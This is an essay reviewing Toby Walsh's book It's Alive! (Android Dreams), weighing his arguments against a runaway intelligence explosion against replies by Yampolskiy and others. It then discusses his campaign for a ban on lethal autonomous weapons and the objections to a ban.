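# Toby Walsh's It's Alive! (Android Dreams) and its case against the singularity

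## The 2017 book, its reviews and the idea it disputes

*It's Alive!* is a popular book on artificial intelligence (AI) by Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. It appeared in 2017, a year after a computer program beat one of the world's top players at the board game Go, and while several famous people were warning that AI could end the human race. Walsh expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades. But he doubted that a machine, once intelligent enough, would redesign itself over and over and soon become far more intelligent than its makers. Futurists call that moment the technological singularity. Walsh thought it might never come, and that autonomous weapons, lost jobs and other effects of quite limited AI deserved attention first.

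Walsh studied at Cambridge and Edinburgh and works on automated reasoning, the branch of AI that gets computers to draw logical conclusions. According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Toby Walsh*, he was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and is a fellow of the Australian Academy of Science. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, notes that he has spoken at the United Nations in favour of banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Russia has banned him indefinitely, and the OECD's profile, *Toby Walsh*, attributes this to his advocacy of limits on AI. He wrote the book as someone who builds AI and was already campaigning against one of its dangers.

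### Editions and contents

La Trobe University Press and Black Inc. published *It's Alive!* in Melbourne at the end of July 2017, with the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence from the Logic Piano to Killer Robots*. Hurst published it in Britain that September as *Android Dreams*. Prometheus Books published the American edition, *Machines that think*, in February 2018, and a German translation the same year kept the Australian title.

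The seven chapters fall into three parts. "The AI dream" and "Measuring AI" cover the past. The part on the present has chapters on the state of AI today, its limits and its impact, and the part on the future has one chapter on technological change and one with ten predictions for 2050. In the German edition, *It's Alive*, the chapters on limits and impact take up about 130 pages, nearly half of the main text, while the part on the future takes up fewer than 40. Publishers sold the book on its predictions, but most of it covers the history of AI and its state around 2017.

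The history starts with Aristotle's logic and runs through Leibniz, Boole, Babbage and Ada Lovelace. The logic piano of the subtitle is a mechanical computer that the economist William Stanley Jevons invented in 1870. Walsh explains in the Australian e-book, Perlego's *It's Alive!*, that it solved puzzles with up to four true-or-false variables. In the same chapter, he writes that a program is just data, so it is fairly easy to write one that modifies itself, and that a computer that learns has to do something of the kind. He therefore accepts that machines can change their own programs, but doubts that such changes would build on one another in a runaway process leading to the singularity.

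In the prologue to *It's Alive!*, Walsh argues that the public makes two opposite mistakes. People overrate what AI can do now because they see a computer win at Go and assume it could manage other tasks that need intelligence. Walsh calls the Go program an idiot savant, good at one thing and without wishes, so it will never get bored and try online poker. People also underrate the long-run effects of technology because they have a poor feel for exponential growth. Walsh says that AI opens good paths and bad ones, and that society has to choose among them. He would hand decisions to machines only sparingly, even where they decide better.

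That complaint about exponential growth is compatible with the book's case against an exponential runaway. Walsh is happy to extrapolate the exponential trends in computing that human engineers have produced so far. He objects to the idea that machines will take over the engineers' work and speed it up.

### Where the singularity comes from

A year earlier, Walsh had set out the history of the idea in a short academic paper, *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). The paper starts with *John von Neumann*, an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation in which von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke of ever faster technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark was about technology in general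 and did not mention machine intelligence.

The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Walsh's quotation omits the end of Good's sentence, which Impett quotes in *Prometheus Wired*. It adds the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, so the worry about control was already part of Good's original argument.

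Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, gave the event its popular name. In 1993 he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolated from technological trends and arrived at about 2045. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil keeps that date but uses "singularity" to mean people connecting their brains to AI and multiplying their intelligence a millionfold, which is a different event from the one Good imagined. In some disputes about whether the singularity is near, the two sides are talking about different events.

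Until 2014 the singularity interested mostly enthusiasts. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that machines far more capable than people would threaten human existence. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, because it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" while slow biological evolution held people back. Good had described the same mechanism but with a better outcome. Elon Musk said AI was probably the greatest existential threat, and early in 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on making it safe.

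In the prologue, Walsh contrasts quotes from Hawking and Musk with the views of Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who thought the fears far-fetched, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It bothers Walsh that physicists and entrepreneurs from outside the field are prophesying the end of humanity, and he suggests listening to the people who work in it. He also asks whether those people might be too close to the work to see the risks, which is a fair question to ask about himself. His own list of worried people includes Alan Turing, who warned in a 1951 radio talk that thinking machines might come to outthink people, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Their presence makes it hard to divide the two sides into insiders and outsiders, so Walsh's argument can't rest on his credentials.

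### What Walsh means by it, and what he grants

In his 2016 paper, Walsh defines the technological singularity as the point at which people have built a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself to be more intelligent, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially and quickly exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. This is narrower than Good's version, which has no set rate of growth. A machine that improved itself steadily until it was far above human level would fit Good's description reasonably well, but not Walsh's.

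He adds two mathematical quibbles. The first is that exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense. The function $2^t$ doubles with every unit of time, but its value and slope are finite at every date. By contrast, $1/(1-t)$ equals 10 at $t = 0.9$ and 100 at $t = 0.99$, and has no value at $t = 1$. This kind of growth, called hyperbolic, happens when a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its square, rather than to the quantity itself as in exponential growth. Many proponents of the singularity argue only for exponential growth, so the name overstates their claim.

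The second quibble seems more serious than Walsh allows. Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. For example, $2^t$ grows exponentially, but its base-2 logarithm is $t$, which grows linearly. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, and Walsh supposes that some appropriate and reasonable scale exists. That is fair in a short paper, but it makes his thesis hard to test. Two people could watch the same machines, agree about everything they can do, and still disagree about whether the growth was exponential. The phrase "orders of magnitude" has the same problem. The part of the definition that doesn't depend on the units is whether the machine or the people who build it make the improvements.

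Walsh wrote in 2016 that, like many of his colleagues, he thought superhuman AI was just 30 or 40 years away, which means between 2046 and 2056. The early end of that range is about a year after 2045, Kurzweil's predicted date for the singularity. The two men disagreed about what would happen next. Walsh thought people might have to program much of the superhuman intelligence "painfully" themselves, in which case the effects on the economy and society could be less dramatic than either the optimists or the pessimists expected.

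Walsh gave a different forecast in his next book, *2062*. In the extract published by Scroll.in, he wrote that machines that merely match people were at least half a century away, and possibly a century or more, and this time he reported that most of his colleagues agreed. He doesn't explain the difference in either text, which is a reason not to rely much on either date or on his reports of his colleagues' views.

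Walsh also varies in how strongly he denies the singularity. In the paper alone, he speaks of strong arguments against its possibility, then calls it improbable, then concludes that it might never happen. In the *2062* extract he argues against its inevitability, adding that the 2017 book discussed many of the technical reasons for doubt. Finding one step in Good's chain that could fail is enough to show that a runaway is not inevitable. Showing that it is improbable also requires saying how likely the failure is, and Walsh attaches no probability to any of his six arguments.

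### What the reviewers made of it

Reviewers liked the book, mainly because it was readable and calm. In *'Machines That Think' predicts the future of artificial intelligence*, a Science News review of the American edition, Maria Temming recommends it to anyone who has heard the hype and wants a critical assessment. She enjoys the conversational style and the endnotes, and notes Walsh's unapologetic love of puns. When she discusses the future, she writes mostly about jobs and weapons. The closest she comes to the singularity is mentioning technical hurdles that may curb AI development.

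Chris Saliba, a Melbourne bookseller, reviewed the book twice, both times under the title *It's Alive!*. In the trade magazine *Books+Publishing*, he praised its "refreshingly non-technical language" and listed the questions it raises, including self-aware computers, the ethics of driverless cars, automated war and unemployment. On his blog, he reported that Walsh regards automated weapons as the biggest threat AI poses to society (Saliba, 2017). Another blogger, Donald Clark, recommended *Android Dreams* in *Is there one book you'd recommend as an introduction to AI?* (Clark, 2017). He particularly enjoyed Walsh's attack on a well-known estimate that 47 per cent of jobs are at risk. He mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence* only to complain that it was dense and needed a good edit.

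The two most prestigious reviews are the least useful here. In the *New Statesman*'s *Books of the year 2017, part three* (2017), the science writer Michael Brooks wrote a single paragraph on the book. He called it sober and thoughtful and its conclusions about AI's likely impact sensible, without stating any of them. The publisher's page, Hurst Publishers' *Android Dreams* (2017), quotes an extract from the *Financial Times* review. The reviewer finds Walsh persuasive that AI will eventually matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and calls the book sparky and provocative. Hurst chose the extract to sell copies, so it is poor evidence of whether the reviewer had reservations.

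The American publicity featured the singularity prominently. The description at Simon & Schuster (2018) lists whether one is near among the book's main questions, and credits Walsh with the conclusion that AI, if people plan well, could be the last invention they will ever need to make. That phrase comes from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. San Francisco Book Review's *Machines That Think* (2018), a four-star review, names the singularity as one topic among several and reassures readers that "we should be okay for a while". None of these reviewers tested Walsh's case against runaway AI. Their praise is decent evidence that he explained AI clearly to outsiders, but not evidence of whether he was right about Good's argument.

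The most searching review came from a computer scientist four years after the book. Dubhashi (2021), in *AI futures*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, compared the book with Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence*. He much preferred Walsh and Mitchell, whose worries about bugs, bias and jobs he found more down to earth, but he showed that one of Walsh's forecasts was wrong. Walsh had written that getting the Go program AlphaGo to play even chess well would take significant human effort. Soon afterwards its successor, AlphaZero, trained for four hours by playing chess against itself, without using any human games, and then beat the reigning computer champion by 28 wins to none in a 100-game match. Walsh was right that the Go program would not learn another game without human help, since people at its developer, DeepMind, designed the more general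 method. But he had badly overestimated how much chess-specific work they would need to do.

Dubhashi was less careful about the singularity. He acknowledged that Walsh considers machines more intelligent than people possible in principle, but then described both Walsh and Mitchell as sceptics about superintelligence, with arguments for why it may never be possible. He did not examine those arguments, and the label is wrong for Walsh, who in 2016 had forecast a superhuman machine for about 2050.

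## Six arguments against runaway growth, and the replies

Walsh's 2016 paper set out six arguments against runaway growth. *AI Magazine* reprinted it in the autumn of 2017, a few months after the book came out. Walsh changed little beyond dropping a remark that people use only a fraction of their brains' capacity. Critics responded to the paper rather than the book, so the paper is the source to use.

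The fullest reply is *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), in which Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the six arguments one by one. He had published much the same objections a year before Walsh did, but he leaned towards thinking that a singularity would happen. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) discusses the arguments in about a page and finds them "far from conclusive". It takes Walsh to be saying that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. Most of the replies only describe ways in which a runaway could happen, which doesn't refute that modest claim. They count for more against his stronger claim that a runaway is improbable.

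Walsh's two mathematical quibbles, about infinity and about the choice of scale, affect how to read all six arguments. A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, but it doesn't do the same for hyperbolic growth such as $1/(1-t)$. The base-2 logarithm of that function is about 3.3 at $t = 0.9$, 6.6 at $t = 0.99$ and 20 at $t = 0.999999$, and it still goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. Growth that has a ceiling also still has one on a logarithmic scale. It is therefore more useful to ask whether growth has a ceiling, and how far above human level that ceiling is, than whether the growth is strictly exponential.

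### Speed and the human threshold

Proponents of the singularity often point out that electronics is much faster than brain tissue, and that the advantage doubles every two years or so under Moore's law. Walsh answers with Vinge's idea that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. In the extract from *2062* published by Scroll.in, he adds that such a dog has no complex language and would still dream of squirrels and sticks, only more quickly. Walsh also doubts that a higher clock speed can replace the years of experience and training that human intelligence takes.

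Yampolskiy replies that nobody has run the experiment. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and he speculates that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decent chess. His computing example is stronger. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, but a fast enough version could do it. Speed creates a new ability here, but only because somebody has already written the speech recognition program.

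Everitt and colleagues mention brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, which would start from a person instead of a dog. They also cite Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than people. At that speed, it would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. Its experiments would not all speed up to match, and neither would the factories that make its chips, so that day would probably produce much less than 2,700 years of research, though still a lot.

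The dog argument works against anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence, but it does little against Good, whose process begins with a machine that can already design machines. Walsh's own account of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is also hard to reconcile with the argument. He says recent advances came largely from bigger data sets and deeper networks, which needed more processing power. Extra computing power therefore produced something closer to a bigger brain than to a faster one.

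Walsh next questions the assumption that human intelligence is a tipping point. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that machines would match people only briefly before surpassing them. Walsh asks which people he means, the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we thought, and Walsh expects AI to show the same about our intelligence. He allows that a tipping point may exist, but in *2062* he argues that it is unlikely to be below the human level, because people could then probably simulate such a machine and start the process today. If it is far above the human level, people may not be clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

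Yampolskiy defends the human level with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He concludes that human-level intelligence is equivalent to a universal machine, which can run any program. But the same reasoning applies to an old home computer with unlimited memory, which is also universal and shows no sign of redesigning itself.

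A simpler reason to care about the human level is that people are the ones who improve AI now. A machine that matches them at this work adds to the workforce, and its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow. The relevant threshold is skill at AI research, which a machine could reach while still being worse than people at many other things. This also weakens the *2062* argument, because people can simulate a machine only once they know how to design it. Yampolskiy himself doesn't rule out self-improvement by a machine below the human level. Walsh is right, though, that reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee that the next step will be as easy as the last.

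### Learning a task and improving the learner

Walsh considers the meta-intelligence argument one of his strongest. He says that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that if machine learning produces a human-level AI, people will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and get an AI more intelligent than any human. Walsh asks why that should be likely. He argues that progress in learning algorithms has been neither quick nor easy, and that many algorithms reach a level of performance on a task that further tuning can't raise.

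Walsh's example in *2062* is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. The system still takes as long to learn Mandarin as it did the first time, and its skill at transcription has not improved deep learning in general. People had to improve the algorithms. People also struggle to improve how they themselves learn. Scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century, and learning a second language is as laborious as ever.

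The evidence is sound, but it comes from specialised systems such as a Mandarin transcriber, which nobody expected to do research. For a system whose task is machine-learning research, getting better at the task means getting better at improving learners. Yampolskiy makes nearly this point when he argues that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior in AI research, and would improve its successor if improvement were possible. He concedes that whether it is possible remains speculative, and calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's.

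The comparison with people is even weaker, because Good's argument only requires a machine to design a better machine, not to raise its own intelligence. People have made AI far more capable without changing their own brains much. As Yampolskiy notes, software also has advantages over brains, since engineers can copy it, edit its code quickly and run it without breaks.

What the objection leaves open is how much better a better researcher's results will be. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on an answer to this, which he calls the proportionality thesis. As Yampolskiy states it, a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the AIs that come next. Suppose that people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and after $n$ generations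 the level is

$$I_n = I_0 \times 1.1^n.$$

If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence passes ten times the starting level at the 25th generation and a hundred times at the 49th. If instead the second machine improves on the first by only 5 per cent, the third on the second by 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process. There is no explosion in this second series, even though every machine is more intelligent than its maker.

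Chalmers's induction is therefore valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the proportionality thesis. Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy offers a measurement that would support or refute that thesis. It is an empirical claim, and measurements of AI's contribution to AI research, which hardly existed in 2017, are more relevant to it than arguments about dogs or Copernicus.

### Diminishing returns

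Walsh's fourth argument bases the same doubt on past experience. AI research, he says, tends to make easy progress at first and then run into great difficulty, which helps explain why early researchers were too optimistic. A system could improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below some fixed level. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, he writes, the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

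In numbers, the machine starts at 1 and its successors add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on:

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots$$

Each step covers half the remaining distance to 2, so the total approaches 2 without passing it. The ceiling depends on the size of the first step as well as on the halving. If the first improvement adds 10 to the starting level of 1, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 21. Diminishing returns of this kind rule out unlimited growth, but they allow a machine far above the human level.

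Yampolskiy answers that shrinking improvements need not have a ceiling at all. His example is the harmonic series:

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5} + \dots$$

The terms shrink towards zero, yet the sum eventually passes every number. The third and fourth terms add up to more than a half, as do the next four and the eight after those. There is always another group that adds more than a half, so the sum grows without limit. But it grows extremely slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. The table compares this series with Walsh's and with the constant 10 per cent improvement that the proportionality thesis allows.

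| Improvement in each generation, starting from 1 | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the current level | 2.6 | about 13,800 | none |
| 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on | 1.999 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on | 3.0 | 5.2 | none |

Yampolskiy has shown that diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling, but not that they allow exponential growth. His own example, the harmonic series, grows far more slowly than that. A machine improving at that rate would seem stagnant long before the sum reached 10.

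These figures show growth per generation, but the singularity is a claim about growth over years. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into two years. On paper, the harmonic series would become infinite by the end of the second year, a true mathematical singularity, while Walsh's series would still be below 2. If each generation instead takes twice as long as the last, ten generations with a steady 10 per cent improvement would take 1,023 years and multiply intelligence by 2.6. No real development cycle can keep halving for ever, because training and testing take time, but a few halvings could make a slow series look fast for a while. Walsh's argument needs an assumption about how long each generation takes, which he doesn't supply.

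Walsh does offer a reason to expect diminishing returns. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that understanding natural systems takes more and more specialised knowledge the deeper it goes. They called this the complexity brake and thought it would slow the understanding of cognition. Walsh adds that even exponential improvement in AI may not be enough if the problems get harder faster still. Yampolskiy replies that a machine's discoveries might also grow in importance as the machine improves, and he considers it "just as possible" that returns won't diminish. He gives no evidence for those even odds, and the year before Walsh's paper he had written that diminishing returns set in quickly.

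Growing difficulty slows progress in many fields, but extra effort can sometimes make up for it. Walsh cites two exponential trends in computing. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1975, and the number of computations per joule of energy doubled every 19 months from the 1950s. Those problems also got harder, and engineers kept up by adding people and money. AI that does research would also add labour. Whether it would add enough depends on how fast the problems get harder, which nobody has measured well for intelligence in general.

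Diminishing returns remain a standard objection. An appendix to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists them among the main criticisms of rapid self-improvement, along with physical and theoretical limits. It also lists the difficulty of evaluation, which Walsh's six arguments leave out. A machine that changes itself has to find out whether the change was an improvement, and this gets harder as its abilities move beyond what people can check.

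### Physical limits and hard problems

Walsh's fifth argument is that intelligence may have limits, as physics does. Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Complex systems also show regularities that act as limits, such as Dunbar's number, which puts the number of stable relationships in a human group at between 100 and 250. Walsh concedes that electronic machines probably have much higher physical limits than brains, and that there is no reason to think people are close to the maximum intelligence. But he also sees little reason to think that the maximum is far above us.

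The evidence Walsh cites on that last point tends to support the opposite view. Dunbar's number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size across primates, so it suggests that a bigger brain raises the limit. The speed of light is also a high limit, about three million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, which travel at roughly a hundred metres a second. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to affect anything people would notice. He adds that the physical constants might be changing, a much weaker argument that he doesn't need. A limit means growth must stop somewhere, but to show that machines won't far exceed people, Walsh would have to show that the limit is low.

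The sixth argument concerns problems that are hard for any computer. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size $n$ of the input, usually in the worst case, which is the most awkward input of that size. If a method takes $2^n$ steps, a computer twice as fast can handle inputs just one unit larger in the same time, so exponential growth in speed gives only linear growth in the size of problem it can solve. Walsh points out that some methods are worse than exponential. One that tries every ordering of $n$ items takes $n!$ steps, so going from 20 items to 21 multiplies the work by 21. If speed doubles every two years, it takes nearly nine years for computers to become fast enough to handle that extra item in the same time. There are also undecidable problems, which no program can solve for every input however long it runs.

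Walsh anticipates the reply that AI seldom needs a perfect answer to the worst case. Programs use heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough on the inputs people care about. But he claims that heuristics also have fundamental limits, and that a superhuman intelligence could not find even a good approximate answer to some kinds of problem.

A result from October 2026 supports him. OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is roughly that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), it follows that for a whole range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better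 than one standard approximation technique is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

One of these problems is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of these links. Guaranteeing 88 per cent on every network is now provably NP-hard. No machine, however intelligent, can do it quickly unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for all those other problems too. Almost no expert believes that, but nobody has ruled it out. Aaronson (2026) wrote in late November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

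Other supposed limits turned out to be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of short conditions. It held that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that a Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) says that researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis. Within a month, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

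OpenAI's algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP and the limits on approximation are unaffected. But the episode is a warning against treating a widely believed limit as a proved one.

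Yampolskiy is too optimistic in thinking that different kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, would avoid most of these limits. Quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems, and most experts don't expect them to solve NP-hard ones quickly. His other reply is much better. He argues that a machine doesn't need to solve impossible problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

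The hard limits apply to people as well, so they don't keep people ahead of machines. For example, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee 88 per cent of the optimum on Max-Cut. An AI subject to that limit found the proof after human experts had tried for more than twenty years. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for much of her career, told Aaronson that the proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code.

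Complexity could still slow a runaway if designing better AI were itself one of the hard problems. In the worst case it partly is, since finding the best possible settings for even a very small neural network is NP-hard. But engineers train enormous networks every day, because they need only good settings and the networks they train are not worst cases. For complexity to count against an intelligence explosion, Walsh would have to show that good-enough improvements to AI also become intractable, and at a level not far above our own, which the paper doesn't attempt.

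## Autonomous weapons, jobs and other harms from limited AI

Walsh's warnings about present-day AI do not depend on whether he is right about the singularity. In *2062* he wrote that most of AI's real dangers need "only the stupid AI we have today". The review blog Mal Warwick on Books quotes this line along with his examples, which include the loss of privacy, police software that learns from records of past discrimination, and wealth collecting in a few technology companies. He has since added the worry that people will lose the ability to think for themselves, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Some AI risks more subtle than others*. None of these harms requires a machine that can improve itself, so Walsh wanted rules long before anyone builds human-level AI, and he campaigned hardest for rules on weapons.

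### Two open letters

In July 2015 Walsh and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories warned that weapons able to choose and attack targets by themselves would be technically feasible within years, not decades. One of their examples was an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. They did not count cruise missiles, or drones whose human pilots make every targeting decision, as autonomous weapons. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

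*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) announced a letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had already signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The researchers were well placed to judge how soon such weapons could exist, but much of the case for a ban is about how wars start and how treaties work, and most of them had no special knowledge of either.

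In August 2017, a few weeks after *It's Alive!* came out, Walsh released a second letter in Melbourne, this time to the United Nations from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries. Musk signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to the university press release in Scimex's *Killer robots* (2017), only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban before. The release describes the letter as a call for a ban, but the closing plea it quotes is vaguer, asking the UN "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The release also recommends Walsh's new book.

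### Cheap weapons and an arms race

Walsh's argument starts with weapons that armies already had. In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, an extract from *2062* published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he describes the Predator drone, which flies itself much of the time but leaves the decision to fire to a soldier. Replacing the soldier with a computer is a small technical step. The drone's weakest point is its radio link, which an enemy can jam, so armies have a good reason to want a drone that picks its own targets and doesn't need the link.

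Anyone who wanted to do harm on a large scale used to have to persuade, train, feed and pay an army. Walsh writes that one programmer could control hundreds or thousands of autonomous weapons. He therefore counts them as weapons of mass destruction, even though each may carry only a small charge. I don't think this argument depends on how clever the machines are, because a drone that follows its program can't refuse an order to massacre civilians, as soldiers can.

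Such weapons would also spread more easily than nuclear ones, which require fissile material, skilled physicists and the resources of a state. In *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, given to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, Walsh pointed out that terrorists could use them long before they were accurate enough for a responsible army. A weapon that kills the wrong person half the time may cause more terror than a precise one.

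Walsh expects an arms race because only other autonomous systems could defend against swarms of these weapons. He also fears that two automated armies could start a war by accident, much as stock-trading programs sometimes set each other off and crash prices within minutes. Unlike those trades, which the exchange can cancel, the first shots of a war could not be undone.

In the book, as Science News quotes it, Walsh predicts "exponential growth in the capabilities of autonomous weapons". He calls this Schwarzenegger's law, after the star of the *Terminator* films, "to remind us of where it will end". Human engineers would drive this growth, so the prediction doesn't conflict with his doubts about runaway self-improvement. But Walsh gives no unit of capability or doubling time, which makes his law as hard to test as the singularity he criticises. His case for a ban doesn't depend on the law,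 because thousands of cheap drones would let one person do the work of an army even if the drones never improved.

### The objections to a ban

The philosopher Jai Galliott attacked the 2015 letter within days, arguing in part that autonomous weapons already exist, such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Walsh replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation, that the letter concerned only offensive weapons. He added that existing weapons can still be banned, since anti-personnel mines existed long before the treaty against them.

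The line between offence and defence is less clear than he makes it. His example of an offensive system in *Why we should ban killer robots* (Walsh, 2015) is a Samsung sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas, which he says can kill intruders four kilometres away. A gun that guards a border is about as defensive as one that guards a ship. The difference is that the sentry gun shoots at people. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, makes the same distinction and sets aside antimissile systems, which are autonomous, because they target missiles.

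Other critics think robots might fight more humanely than soldiers. The technology journalist Evan Ackerman, quoted in Gizmodo, asked whether armed robots could outperform armed humans and reduce casualties on both sides. Walsh considers this the most interesting and challenging argument against him. He replied in 2015 that robots could not tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate, as the laws of war require. He also cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by American drone strikes were not the intended targets, and expected a computer to do worse. But humans ordered those strikes, so the figure is at least as much an argument against human judgement.

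Anthony Finn, a defence researcher at the University of South Australia, argued in Scimex's collection of expert comments that the laws of war require reasonable conduct rather than perfection, and that existing missiles that find their own way to a target may already have reduced civilian deaths. On this view, autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful.

Walsh has two better replies. The first is that even a robot programmed to obey the law can be hacked, and its owner may remove the safeguards. The second is that an army can get most of the humanitarian benefit while a person still chooses the target. Walsh described a weapon that a human fires and that acts on its own only to break off the attack if the target turns out not to be legitimate. This would save civilians whom a soldier had misidentified. But full autonomy attracts armies because a drone could keep choosing new targets after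 losing contact, which this weapon could not do.

Diplomats have also spent years debating what counts as an autonomous weapon. Walsh thinks this is a distraction, because the UN treaties on nuclear weapons never define a nuclear weapon. He expects an informal understanding to emerge that would permit a missile like Britain's Brimstone, which finds its target after launch, and rule out weapons that operate on their own for minutes, hours or days. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because a nuclear warhead is a distinctive physical object, while engineers can add autonomy to any weapon, as Walsh himself says.

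The same fact makes cheating hard to detect. An inspector can't easily tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires a human order, and a software update could change that overnight. Mary-Anne Williams, a robotics researcher in Sydney who had signed the 2015 letter, warned in 2017 that enforcement would be "highly problematic" and that a ban could leave law-abiding countries defenceless against those that ignored it.

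Walsh expects a ban on autonomous weapons to work more through stigma than through inspection. Arms companies don't sell lasers designed to blind people, although the technology is available, and countries have destroyed more than 40 million anti-personnel mines since the 1997 treaty. He concedes that some states break such bans but thinks a partly effective ban is worth having. He also argues that countries don't need chemical weapons to deter those who use them, since they have other military, economic and diplomatic means.

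These precedents are encouraging, but armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. By Walsh's own account, autonomous weapons are cheap, tireless and hard to jam, and may be the only defence against weapons of the same kind. Stigma has to be much stronger to stop armies from using a weapon they think they need. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave even the mine treaty, because of the threat from Russia.

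### The UN talks in 2026

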